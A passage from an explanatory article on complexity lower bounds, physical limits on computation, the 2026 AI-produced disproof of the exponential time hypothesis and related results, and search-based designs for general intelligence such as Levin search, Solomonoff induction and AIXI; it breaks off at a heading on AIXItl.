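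Even on growing boards, the lower bounds concern the worst cases. According to Stockmeyer and Meyer's *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, such a bound usually means that, for some constant c greater than 1, every algorithm takes at least c^n steps on infinitely many inputs, where n is the input's length. The constant may be only slightly above 1. If it were 1.0001, the bound would reach a year's work for a machine doing 10^18 steps a second only at inputs of almost 600,000 symbols.

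### Planning and logic

Planning is closer than board games to what people expect of a general intelligence. In the standard form of the problem, n yes-or-no facts describe a situation, and a list of actions can change them. Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from a building where any door may be locked, and it can see only the room it is in. Its plan has to branch on whether each door opens. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, proved that deciding whether some plan is certain to succeed in such problems is complete for double exponential time, meaning 2^(2^(n^k)) steps for some fixed k.

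The second exponential arises because the robot sees only part of the building. With n facts there are 2^n possible situations. A robot that sees everything always knows which one it is in, but a robot with a partial view has to plan for every situation consistent with what it has seen so far, and there are 2^(2^n) sets of situations. Ten facts give 1,024 situations but about 10^308 sets. Rintanen also gave new proofs that the problem is EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in EXPTIME, when the robot sees everything, and EXPSPACE-hard when it sees nothing. All three results apply to planners that must answer correctly for every problem, not to those that may give up on some.

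Some of the highest lower bounds come from logic, which early AI researchers hoped to use as a general language for reasoning. Presburger arithmetic consists of statements about whole numbers that use only addition, comparison and logical words such as "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". For example, it can express the statement that 7 is the largest amount that coins of 3 and 5 cannot pay exactly. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true.

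In *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, Fischer and Rabin (1974) proved a lower bound for every algorithm that decides whether statements about adding whole numbers are true. For some positive constant c and all sufficiently large n, there is a statement of n symbols on which the algorithm takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps. For statements about adding real numbers, they proved a lower bound of 2^(cn).

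They wrote short statements about enormous numbers. Adding a fixed number of symbols to a statement squares the range of numbers whose products it can define. After n extensions the range reaches about 2^(2^n), and a single number with 2^n binary digits can record an exponentially long computation. For whole numbers, a further step using remainders after division by primes increases the range by another exponential.

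The same bounds apply to the length of proofs. For any set of axioms that a computer can easily recognise, some true statements of n symbols have no proof shorter than about 2^(2^(cn)) symbols, so for large n even a mathematician with perfect intuition could not write one down in a lifetime.

Even so, Presburger arithmetic is a standard tool for checking software. Haase (2018), in *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic*, calls it the first choice for reasoning about systems with infinitely many states. The best general algorithms take triple exponential time, but the lower bound depends on statements in which the number of switches between "for all" and "there exists" grows with length. Practical statements rarely have this form, and the problem is much easier when there are few switches.

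The logic WS1S (weak monadic second-order theory of one successor) is harder still. Its variables stand for whole numbers or finite sets of them, and its basic statements are that y is the number after x and that x belongs to the set S. It can express, for example, that every non-empty finite set has a largest member. J. Richard Büchi and Calvin Elgot showed around 1960 that an algorithm can decide whether any given statement in WS1S is true.

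In 1972 Meyer proved that any algorithm whose running time is at most 2^(2^(2^n)), or a similar tower of exponentials of any other fixed height, fails on some statements. The standard method turns a statement into a simple machine that recognises its solutions, and each switch between "for all" and "there exists" can make the machine exponentially larger. Here too, programs have decided many statements of practical interest.

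### What faster hardware can change

Hartmanis and Stearns described their classes as independent of the speed of a computer's components and supported this with a theorem. Given any machine, they built another that stores two tape squares in one and does two of the original steps at once. Repeating the construction speeds a machine up by any constant factor, so classes whose time limits differ only by a constant factor are the same. A faster computer does finish sooner, but a thousandfold gain adds only about ten variables to a search of 2^n steps (see the growth table).

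Parallel computers have the same limitation, because k processors divide the time by k at best. Physics also limits how many processors a computer can add as the problem grows. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a computation that lasts time T can use only the processors within a distance proportional to T. Levin notes that a system of radius R collapses under its own gravity when it contains many more than R^1.5 atoms, with R measured in the smallest units of length in physics. If every atom within reach performed one step per unit of time, the computer could complete about T^2.5 steps in time T. A search with 2^n steps would then take at least 2^(0.4n) units of time, which is still exponential.

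Quantum computers can search faster than this, but the time still grows exponentially. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can find the one correct candidate among 2^n in about 2^(n/2) tests. It starts with all the candidates at once, each with a weight called an amplitude, and the probability of reading out a candidate is the square of its amplitude. At first every amplitude is 2^(-n/2). Each round of Grover's algorithm raises the amplitude of the correct candidate, at first by about twice that amount, and after roughly 0.8 × 2^(n/2) rounds it is close to 1, so a measurement almost certainly yields the solution. A quantum computer performing 10^18 tests a second, far beyond any that exists, could search through the settings of about 170 variables in a year, compared with 84 for an ordinary computer of the same speed.

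In 1997 Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani published a proof that a quantum algorithm needs on the order of 2^(n/2) tests to find a solution among 2^n candidates if all it can do with a candidate is test it. An algorithm that makes T tests spreads its amplitude over all the candidates, so at least one of them receives very little in all the tests together. Whether or not that candidate is the solution changes the final state by an amount on the order of T/2^(n/2) at most. Unless T is close to 2^(n/2), the algorithm's output is nearly the same either way, so it cannot detect the solution reliably. The proof does not cover algorithms that use the structure of a problem, such as Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring, which runs in polynomial time.

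The hierarchy theorem concerns ordinary deterministic machines, and nobody has proved that a quantum computer would need exponential time for n × n chess, though almost every expert would be very surprised by a fast quantum method. For several harder problems, a polynomial-time quantum method is provably impossible. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer with at most an exponential slowdown, so if a quantum computer solved Rintanen's planning problem in polynomial time, an ordinary one could solve it in single exponential time, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. The same argument applies to Presburger arithmetic and WS1S. Chess with a ban on repeated positions also remains hard for quantum computers, because an ordinary computer can simulate any polynomial-time quantum computation using only a polynomial amount of memory.

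### Physical ceilings

Rolf Landauer of IBM argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. At that minimum, the Sun's entire output for a year would be enough for about 4 × 10^54 erasures, or 2^181. A program that erased one bit for each candidate could then test every setting of 181 true-or-false variables. But Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, and Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing by keeping enough information to run every step backwards.

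Bremermann's limit, the source of the 10^93 bits that Dreyfus cited, depends on a computer's mass, not on heat. Bremermann converted the mass into energy with Einstein's formula and divided by Planck's constant, which gives a maximum of roughly 10^47 bits a second for each gram. In 2002 Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, used a later theorem on how fast a system with a given energy can change to estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 elementary operations on 10^90 bits in its history.

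Since 10^120 is roughly 2^400, a computer made of the whole universe and running since the Big Bang could have tried every setting of about 400 true/false variables, at one operation per setting. It could have tried every order of visiting 80 cities. An algorithm that takes 2^(2^n) steps would have finished only up to n = 8. Lloyd's count includes quantum operations, so Grover's algorithm would double the limit for variables to about 800. These limits apply only to programs that test every candidate.

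Levin illustrates how little better engineering would help. In a short time, the gates of a personal computer together perform perhaps 10^23 steps. After centuries of progress, computing machinery might surround the Sun, and its power would depend on the number of photons the Sun emits each second, about 10^46. After billions of years, much of the universe might be turned into a computer, which would still be limited by the universe's total entropy, about 10^92. Each number is the square of the one before, so each stage only doubles the number of variables that a 2^n algorithm can handle, from about 76 to 152 to 304.

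### A circuit larger than the universe

A lower bound on how running time grows with input size might matter only for problems larger than anyone needs to solve. By the end of 1973 theorists had proved several exponential lower bounds, but nobody had worked out the input size at which one of them becomes prohibitive. Stockmeyer and Meyer did so for WS1S, in a proof that first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis and was not published in a journal until 2002.

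Running time is the wrong measure of difficulty here because WS1S restricted to statements of at most 610 symbols is a finite problem, like ordinary chess. A machine with all the answers built in could decide any such statement in the time it takes to read it. Stockmeyer and Meyer therefore counted the gates in a circuit, where each gate combines two bits into one by a rule such as "and" or "or". A table of answers can also be built as a circuit, so a lower bound on the number of gates applies to it too.

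Their version of WS1S has an alphabet of 63 symbols, so six bits can encode each symbol. The circuit takes a statement of 610 symbols as 3,660 bits of input and outputs 1 if the statement is true. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that any such circuit has more than 10^125 gates. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit into the known universe, which has room for at most 10^125 tightly packed protons.

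There are 2^(2^m) functions that turn m bits into a single bit, far more than there are small circuits, so some of these functions need very large circuits. With m = 429, some function needs more than 2^419 gates. The first function this hard in a fixed ordering has a short definition, and Stockmeyer and Meyer found a way to write "the first hard function gives 1 for the input x" as a WS1S statement of 610 symbols. A small circuit for WS1S could then compute the hard function, with a few extra gates to insert x into the statement. This would contradict the function's hardness, so the circuit for WS1S needs at least 2^416 gates, or about 1.7 × 10^125.

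Stockmeyer and Meyer compare the argument to Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables", itself only eighteen syllables long. The method also descends from the diagonal argument and, like that argument, does not use the circuit's internal structure.

Allowing a circuit to make random choices and be wrong one time in three makes almost no difference, since it still requires 10^125 gates for statements of 614 symbols. Quantum circuits must also grow exponentially with the length of the statement, but Stockmeyer and Meyer did not calculate how many gates they would need. The novelist Frederik Pohl used the theorem in *Beyond the Blue Event Horizon* (1980) to explain why a far-future supercomputer cannot solve every problem people give it.

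The method works for WS1S because short WS1S statements can describe any exponentially long computation. NP-complete problems do not seem to allow this. As of 2002, the best proven lower bound for a problem in NP was about three gates per input bit, for circuits that may use any kind of gate in any arrangement.

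## NP-complete problems and the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis

Nobody has proved a lower bound like the one for WS1S for any NP-complete problem, so theorists have had to rely on conjectures. In October 2026, AI models disproved one of the most widely used, the exponential time hypothesis.

### What Cook, Levin and Karp proved

Cook and Levin had to show that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. All they could assume about such a problem was that some program checks evidence for its "yes" answers in polynomial time, so they translated the running of that program into a formula. The formula has variables for the evidence and for the contents of every memory cell after every step. Its conditions require the memory to start with the right contents, each cell to follow from its neighbours one step earlier, as in Levin's game, and the program to accept. A solution to the formula consists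 of valid evidence and a complete record of the program accepting it, so one exists exactly when the answer is "yes". For a program that takes t steps, this simple version needs about t^2 variables. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, put the smallest known version at about t log t.

In 1972 Karp reduced SAT to problems that seem to have nothing to do with logic, such as colouring, packing and routing. One was clique, which generalises the problem of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another.

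For the earlier formula "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)", Karp's reduction creates one person for each entry in each condition, six in all: a and b from the first condition, "not a" and c from the second, and "not b" and "not c" from the third. Two people are friends if they come from different conditions and their entries do not contradict each other. For example, a and "not a" are not friends. Nine of the 15 pairs are friends.

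Any three people who are all friends must come from three different conditions, so choosing them picks one entry to make true in each condition. No two of them contradict each other, so all three can be true at once. There are two such groups, and they give the formula's two solutions. The group a, c and "not b" makes a and c true and b false, while the group b, "not a" and "not c" makes b true and a and c false.

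A formula with k conditions can be turned in the same way into a search for k people who are all friends with each other, which is the clique problem, so a fast algorithm for clique would also give a fast algorithm for SAT. Because clique is in NP, Cook and Levin's theorem implies that a fast algorithm for SAT would also give one for clique.

None of this shows that SAT or clique is hard. Chess on growing boards is provably hard because the hierarchy theorem shows that some problem in EXPTIME lies outside P. Theorists have reductions for NP too, but no proof that any NP problem lies outside P.

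### Why P versus NP is still open

Theorists have known since 1975 that another diagonal argument cannot supply the guarantee on its own. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered programs with access to an oracle, a device that answers some fixed kind of question in a single step. They described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A diagonal argument runs programs without examining how they work, so it would apply unchanged with any oracle and cannot settle a question whose answer depends on the oracle.

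Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. Michael Sipser of MIT, who spent years on it in the 1980s, says in Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) that "there's no road map". Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, but wrote on 3 December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of manageable size, whatever its weights. Researchers do not understand why neural networks work as well as they do, which makes it hard for them to prove what no network can do.

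Fortnow has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought AI systems were a long way from filling in the details of the proofs in his papers, and four years later they were finding the proofs themselves. His timing forecast therefore deserves less weight than his point that nobody has a promising method.

### The exponential time hypothesis

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish how much time NP-complete problems take to solve. An algorithm that took n^(log₂ n) steps would not be polynomial, but for 1,000 variables it would need about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for brute force.

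In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a more exact conjecture about 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. The hypothesis is that for some constant ε greater than 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(εn) steps.

The history of 3-SAT algorithms fitted this well, as researchers had repeatedly lowered the exponent but it always remained a fixed fraction of n. Lecture notes from Columbia University cite an exact algorithm from 2018 that takes about 1.328^n steps, or 2^(0.41n). On the growth table's machine, this raises the limit from 84 variables to about 207. Under ETH, further improvements could not push the fraction below some positive constant.

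ETH let theorists use reductions to estimate running times. Karp's reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with m conditions into a network of at most 3m people. An algorithm that could find cliques among N people in fewer than 2^(δN) steps for every δ > 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^(3δm) steps or fewer. ETH is stated in terms of variables, and a formula can have far more conditions than variables, but Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane showed how to replace any formula with a manageable collection of formulas that have only a few conditions per variable. So if ETH is true, the time needed to find cliques grows exponentially with the number of people.

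Reductions that enlarge the problem more give weaker lower bounds on running time. One example is finding a round trip through all n points of a network drawn without crossing lines. The reduction produces a network whose size is roughly the square of the formula's, so ETH implies a running time of at least about 2^(c√n) for some constant c > 0, and known algorithms match this. Researchers published hundreds of such results.

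A stronger version, SETH, concerns formulas with longer conditions. It implies that as the conditions lengthen, the exponent gets arbitrarily close to n, so brute force is nearly the best possible method. Theorists even applied SETH to problems in P, such as finding, among many long lists of yes-or-no answers, two lists with no "yes" in the same position. Under SETH, no algorithm for this problem does much better than comparing every pair.

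### How the hypothesis fell

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had disproved ETH, and Anthropic published a disproof by its own model the same day. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The O means that the exponent may be larger by a constant factor. Because log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below εn for any fixed ε > 0. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, has verified the disproof with a slightly weaker bound. The algorithm also handles longer conditions, which refutes SETH.

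Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, said he felt vindicated. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said he would like to have "shaken the (actual) hand of the person who disproved ETH".

The algorithm exploits how much easier a formula is when it splits into independent parts. Suppose a formula has 100 variables in two halves of 50, and no condition involves variables from both. A program can count the solutions for each half separately and multiply the two counts, which takes 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Hard formulas do not split, because their conditions tie all the variables together.

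*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) uses an example to explain how the algorithm gets round this. The formula has three variables, x, y and z, and two conditions, "x or y" and "y or z". It has five solutions, and it does not split because both conditions involve y.

The program counts solutions by giving each condition a score of 1 or 0 for every setting of the variables, multiplying the scores, and adding up the products. It then replaces y in the second condition with (1 − T) × y + T × z, where T is a number the program can choose. When T is 0, the condition is unchanged and the total is 5. When T is 1, the condition becomes "z or z", so the formula splits into a part with x and y, which has three solutions, and a part with z, which has one, giving a total of 3. For other values of T, the total does not count solutions, but it still equals 5 −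 2T. The program can therefore calculate the total and the slope of this line at T = 1, where the calculation is easier, and use them to find the total at T = 0.

For a large formula the line becomes a complicated curve, and the program needs its height and several rates of change at a number of values of T. At each of these values the formula almost splits into small groups of variables. The groups affect one another only through a few totals, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the program tries every combination of these totals. Smaller groups are quicker to search but leave more totals to try. Using fewer values of T requires more rates of change, which take a long time to calculate. The hard part of the proof is keeping the total running time well below 2^n. The program still searches each group exhaustively, but each group contains a shrinking share of the variables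 as n grows.

OpenAI obtained its best bound with another method, which combines tables of numbers. Anthropic's algorithm also uses tables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes the algorithm as a network of K tables in which every pair shares a string of bits. Tests ensure that both tables in a pair use the same string. The algorithm rewrites these tests as sums and differences of simpler terms, merges groups of tables separately for each term, and repeats the process on the merged network. Each extra round squares the number of tables the method can handle and multiplies the exponent by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Squaring K doubles its logarithm, so the exponent falls in proportion to 1/√log K, which produces the √log n in the running time.

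### The size at which the new algorithms win

Suppose that the hidden constant in OpenAI's bound is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. At n = 65,536, log log n and √log n are both 4, so the bound is exactly 2^n, the same as brute force. Apart from formulas with fewer than 16 variables, it improves on brute force only above this size. For a million variables it is still about 2^(0.97n). It does not fall below the 2^(0.41n) of the 2018 algorithm until n reaches about 10^142, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

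These figures depend heavily on the constant, which OpenAI did not state. OpenAI's preprint uses natural logarithms, so a constant of 1 would put the bound below 2^n at every size that matters. Dias and Lima calculate that the bound would beat brute force only above about 10^32 variables with a constant of 2, 10^126 with a constant of 3, and 10^3517 with a constant of 10. They then worked through the proof of OpenAI's best bound to find the actual constants. For formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement only when the number of variables and conditions, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

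Majdoddin reports a calculation by Stefan Szeider that OpenAI's curve-based algorithm is identical to exhaustive search for fewer than about 2^(10^10) variables, so it is no faster at those sizes, even though some algorithms run faster than their proofs guarantee. He estimates that Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier methods for 3-SAT only above 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, a threshold he lowered to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) by tightening the construction. He also proved that no algorithm built on the same pattern can beat those methods below about 2^6000 variables.

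OpenAI cautioned that practical improvements "will require significant further research", as The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports. Fortnow predicted that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical SAT solvers use. Majdoddin's limit supports this prediction for one family of algorithms, but it does not exclude a practical algorithm based on a different idea.

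### Problems that gain nothing

The disproof does not give a faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, because reducing that problem to 3-SAT adds too many variables. The formula has to encode each city's position in the tour, which takes about log n bits per city, so it needs at least n log n variables for n cities. For 1,024 cities, that is 10,240 variables. With a hidden constant of 1, the new algorithm would need about 2^10,500 steps, while Bellman's dynamic programming algorithm needs about 2^1,044.

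Subset Sum, the problem of choosing some of n given numbers so that they add up to a target, has the same difficulty. In the hard cases each number has about n digits, and a formula that encodes the addition needs on the order of n^2 variables. The best known algorithm still takes about 2^(n/2) steps.

Some problems do benefit, including vertex cover, which asks for the fewest cameras that can be placed at road junctions so that every road has a camera on at least one end. The number of variables in a formula for vertex cover need only be proportional to the number of junctions, so the problem now has an algorithm faster than 2^(εn) for every ε. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that problems whose solution must form one connected network lack this advantage. The natural way to express connection in a formula again takes about n log n variables.

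Strassle and Subercaseaux avoid the extra logarithm for computations in general. They cut a checking program's run into short blocks and write a separate set of conditions for every possible pattern of movement between blocks of memory. If checking takes t steps, the search for evidence then takes 2^O(t/√log t) steps, which confirms a conjecture by Richard Lipton. This does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because reading the distances between all pairs of n cities already takes about n^2 steps, and 2^(n^2/√log n) is far larger than 2^n.

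### What happens to the results built on ETH

According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Most such results seem to survive in a weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with a conjecture that Richard Stearns, co-author of the hierarchy theorem, published with Harry Hunt in 1990. Under this conjecture, SAT on inputs of length L cannot be solved in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any ε greater than 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because √log n grows so slowly that n/√log n eventually exceeds n^0.99, n^0.999 and so on.

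Brunner and colleagues proved that the usual reductions still work under the older conjecture, with a small loss in the exponent. For the problem of finding a round trip through a network without crossings, ETH excluded running times whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, while the older conjecture excludes 2^(n^0.49). The older conjecture is too weak to establish finer distinctions, such as whether a problem takes 2^k or 2^(k log k) steps. The repaired results still depend on an unproved conjecture, and Brunner and colleagues discuss what to fall back on if it also fails.

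### Approximate answers and the Unique Games Conjecture

A person who needs a delivery route rarely insists on the shortest one, and some hard problems become easy when a good answer is enough. One method for the camera problem is to pick any road without a camera, put one at each end, and repeat until every road has one. The roads picked share no junctions, so any solution needs at least one camera for each of them. This method uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum.

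The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that this factor of two is essentially the best possible. Khot and Oded Regev showed that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a solution within 1.99 times the minimum is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof of the conjecture.

The conjecture concerns equations such as x − y = 3, in which the numbers wrap around as on a clock face. If some assignment satisfies every equation, finding one is easy, because choosing one variable's value determines its neighbours' values, then theirs, and so on. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) includes Moshkovitz's summary of the case where a few equations are wrong. Given a system in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies even 1%, provided the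 numbers wrap around at a large enough value. Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, identifies a new kind of error-correcting code as the proof's main innovation.

For many other optimisation problems, the theorem shows that a standard technique called semidefinite programming already gives the best guarantee that any polynomial-time algorithm can, unless P = NP. This limit applies to guarantees that hold for every instance, so a heuristic may still come much closer to the best answer on most road maps. The limit also assumes that P ≠ NP, and a proof of that was not among the 372 results OpenAI released that day, which Aaronson said was "surely not for lack of trying".

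### VP and VNP

In November 2026 Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, also checked in Lean, settled an algebraic version of the P versus NP question. Leslie Valiant had posed it in terms of two ways of combining the numbers in an n-by-n table, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In general both combine n! products, but the determinant subtracts half of them. If the table uses ones and zeros to show which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the permanent counts the ways to give each worker a different job.

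Because of the minus signs in the determinant, adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged, so a program can clear most of the table to zeros and finish in about n^3 steps. This shortcut does not work for the permanent. Anthropic's model proved that any calculation of the permanent that uses only addition and multiplication needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds any polynomial, but it grows slowly. If c were 1, it would reach n^2 at n = 256 and n^3 only at about n = 134 million. The best known methods take about 2^n steps.

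The theorem does not settle P versus NP because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. For instance, they can inspect the individual digits of a number and decide what to do next. Fortnow illustrates the difference between the two settings with an example. A program can try random numbers to quickly test whether a formula built from additions and multiplications always equals zero. But a fast test for the corresponding question, whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is always false, would solve SAT.

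### 3SUM, shortest paths and the record of conjectures

Anthropic's n^1.9992 algorithm for 3SUM appeared in October with one for finding the shortest route between every pair of n places. The standard method for shortest routes takes about n^3 steps, and theorists had conjectured that nobody could lower the exponent. The new algorithm takes about n^2.9995 steps when the distances are whole numbers. For a million places, that is less than 1% fewer steps, even if the two methods have equal constant factors. To halve the number of steps, n would have to be about 2^2000.

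On 1 November Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why he believed P ≠ NP, the 3SUM and shortest-paths conjectures, and ETH. His first reason for all four was that many people had looked for fast algorithms and found none. Within a month three of the four had turned out to be false. Many theorists had also wrongly thought the Unique Games Conjecture false.

Gasarch's other reason applied only to P ≠ NP. A fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, while only 15 to 20 problems are known to be equivalent to 3SUM. P = NP would therefore be much more surprising than a slightly faster 3SUM algorithm, but this does not prove that P ≠ NP.

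Theorists have proved the lower bounds for n × n chess, Presburger arithmetic and WS1S, so new algorithms cannot overturn them. Gasarch has suggested new conjectures to replace the disproved ones, among them that no algorithm for 3SUM has an exponent below 1.5, though he joked that an AI would eventually find one with an exponent of 1.499999.

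## Designs for general intelligence that rely on exhaustive search

Complexity theory mostly studies one problem at a time. A few theorists have instead described single methods for solving any problem, which search exhaustively through possible programs rather than possible answers. These methods are the most literal form of general intelligence by brute force, and their exact definitions make it easy to calculate how much computation they would need. Simulating biological evolution would take less computation, but it is still far beyond any existing computer.

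### Levin's universal search

Levin's 1973 paper on NP-completeness also described a procedure, now called Levin search, for solving any problem whose answers are easy to check. Factoring is an example, because multiplying two factors is much easier than finding them. Levin search runs every possible program, checks each program's output, and stops at the first correct answer.

Levin search has to run programs side by side, because some of them never stop. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the time, so each extra bit halves its share. Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a schedule for this. In phase i, every program shorter than i bits runs for 2^(i−l) steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets 4. Levin search uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another,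 which limits phase i to at most 2^i steps in total.

If a program of l bits can find and check an answer in t steps, it finishes in the first phase that allows it t steps, and by then Levin search has taken fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps in total. Levin search is therefore about 2^l times slower than the best program, whatever that program is. The table shows the effect of this slowdown when the best program needs a billion steps and the machine performs 10^18 steps a second, as in the earlier growth table.

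| Length of the best program | Equivalent in ordinary text | Factor 2^l | Time for Levin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2 or 3 characters | about 10^6 | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 bits | 12 characters | about 10^30 | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | about 10^301 | about 10^284 years |

In a year the machine could find programs of up to 54 bits, or about seven characters.

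Levin search is slower than the best program by a factor that does not depend on the size of the problem, so for large enough problems its running time grows no faster than the best program's. If P equals NP, Levin search already finds solutions to satisfiable SAT formulas in polynomial time. OpenAI's algorithm, which disproved the exponential time hypothesis, can find a solution to a satisfiable 3-SAT formula in subexponential time by fixing the variables one at a time and testing whether the rest is still solvable. Levin search must therefore have been able to find these solutions in subexponential time since 1973, though nobody could prove it until 2026. It is still useless in practice. If the new algorithm took 10,000 bits to write down, Levin search would be about 10^3010 times slower.

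Hutter's method reduces the factor to 5 and also covers problems whose answers are hard to check. It searches all possible proofs for ones showing that some program solves the problem within some time limit, and runs the program with the lowest proven limit. But the search adds a fixed amount of work, which roughly doubles with every extra bit in the proof.

### Solomonoff induction

Much of what people call intelligence is predicting things that nobody can check in advance. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, proposed a general rule for prediction that also favours short programs. The observations so far are written as a string of bits, x. Every program whose output begins with x gets a weight of 2^(−l), where l is its length in bits, and M(x) is the sum of these weights. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

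Suppose x is 0101010101. The shortest program that alternates forever might have 15 bits, while the shortest one that prints these ten digits and then only ones might have 25. The first has 1,024 times the weight of the second. If there were no other programs, the rule would give a probability of 99.9% that the next digit is 0.

Solomonoff's rule makes a limited number of bad predictions on any sequence that a program can produce. If a program of l bits produces the entire sequence, M never falls below 2^(−l), because that program always counts towards the sum. M at least halves each time the rule gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most l times. If a 1,000-bit program could produce a world's whole history, the rule would make at most 1,000 of these bad predictions, however long the history.

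The diagonal argument also shows that no computer can apply the rule exactly. If one could, a program could calculate the rule's prediction for each bit and output the opposite, so the rule would be wrong about every bit. But the rule can be wrong only a limited number of times about a sequence that comes from a program of fixed length. The practical obstacle is that many programs output x and then keep running. One of them might output another bit after a trillion steps, or never, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which.

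A computer can raise its estimate of M towards the true value by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how close the estimate is. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), classifies a standard version of Solomonoff's rule as limit computable, meaning that a program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value but cannot determine when the guesses have settled.

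### AIXI

An intelligent system also has to act. In 2000 Hutter combined Solomonoff's rule with planning in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which defines an agent called AIXI. On each turn the agent takes an action, a, and receives an observation, o, and a reward, r, which is a number it should make as large as possible in total. On turn k, AIXI's action is

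aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−l(q))

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | The last turn that counts |
| q | A program that could be the agent's environment, taking in actions and putting out observations and rewards |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | The condition that q, run on a universal computer U with these actions, produces exactly these observations and rewards |
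| Σ 2^(−l(q)) | Solomonoff's weight, added up over every environment that meets the condition |
| [rₖ + … + rₘ] | The total reward from now until the last turn |
| Σ(oₖrₖ), and so on | A sum over everything the agent might observe and receive on that turn |
| max(aₘ), and so on | The assumption that the agent will also choose the best action on later turns |
| arg max(aₖ) | The action now that makes the whole expression largest |

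In a small example, an AIXI agent has two buttons, and only two environments fit its experience so far. The left button gives a reward of 1 in both. The right button gives nothing in the first environment, a program of 10 bits, and 3 in the second, a program of 12 bits. The two extra bits make the second environment a quarter as likely as the first, so its probability is 20%. With one turn left, the right button is worth 0.6 on average, so AIXI presses left. With three turns left, pressing left each time earns 3. Pressing right once shows which environment is real, and the agent can then press the better button twice. This earns 2 in the first environment and 9 in the second, an average of 3.4, so AIXI presses right. Hutter did not need to add a separate rule for exploring, because the formula already accounts for the value of information.

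*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) offers a reason to accept this kind of definition by deriving Solomonoff induction, and by extension AIXI, from requirements on an agent's behavior, such as rationality and consistency over time.

AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff's rule. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how much harder, and Leike's thesis extends the work. AIXI in its standard form is not limit computable, so a program that keeps improving its estimates may never settle on a best action. One reason is that when two actions are equally good, estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter proved that a version of AIXI with such a margin is limit computable.

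### AIXItl

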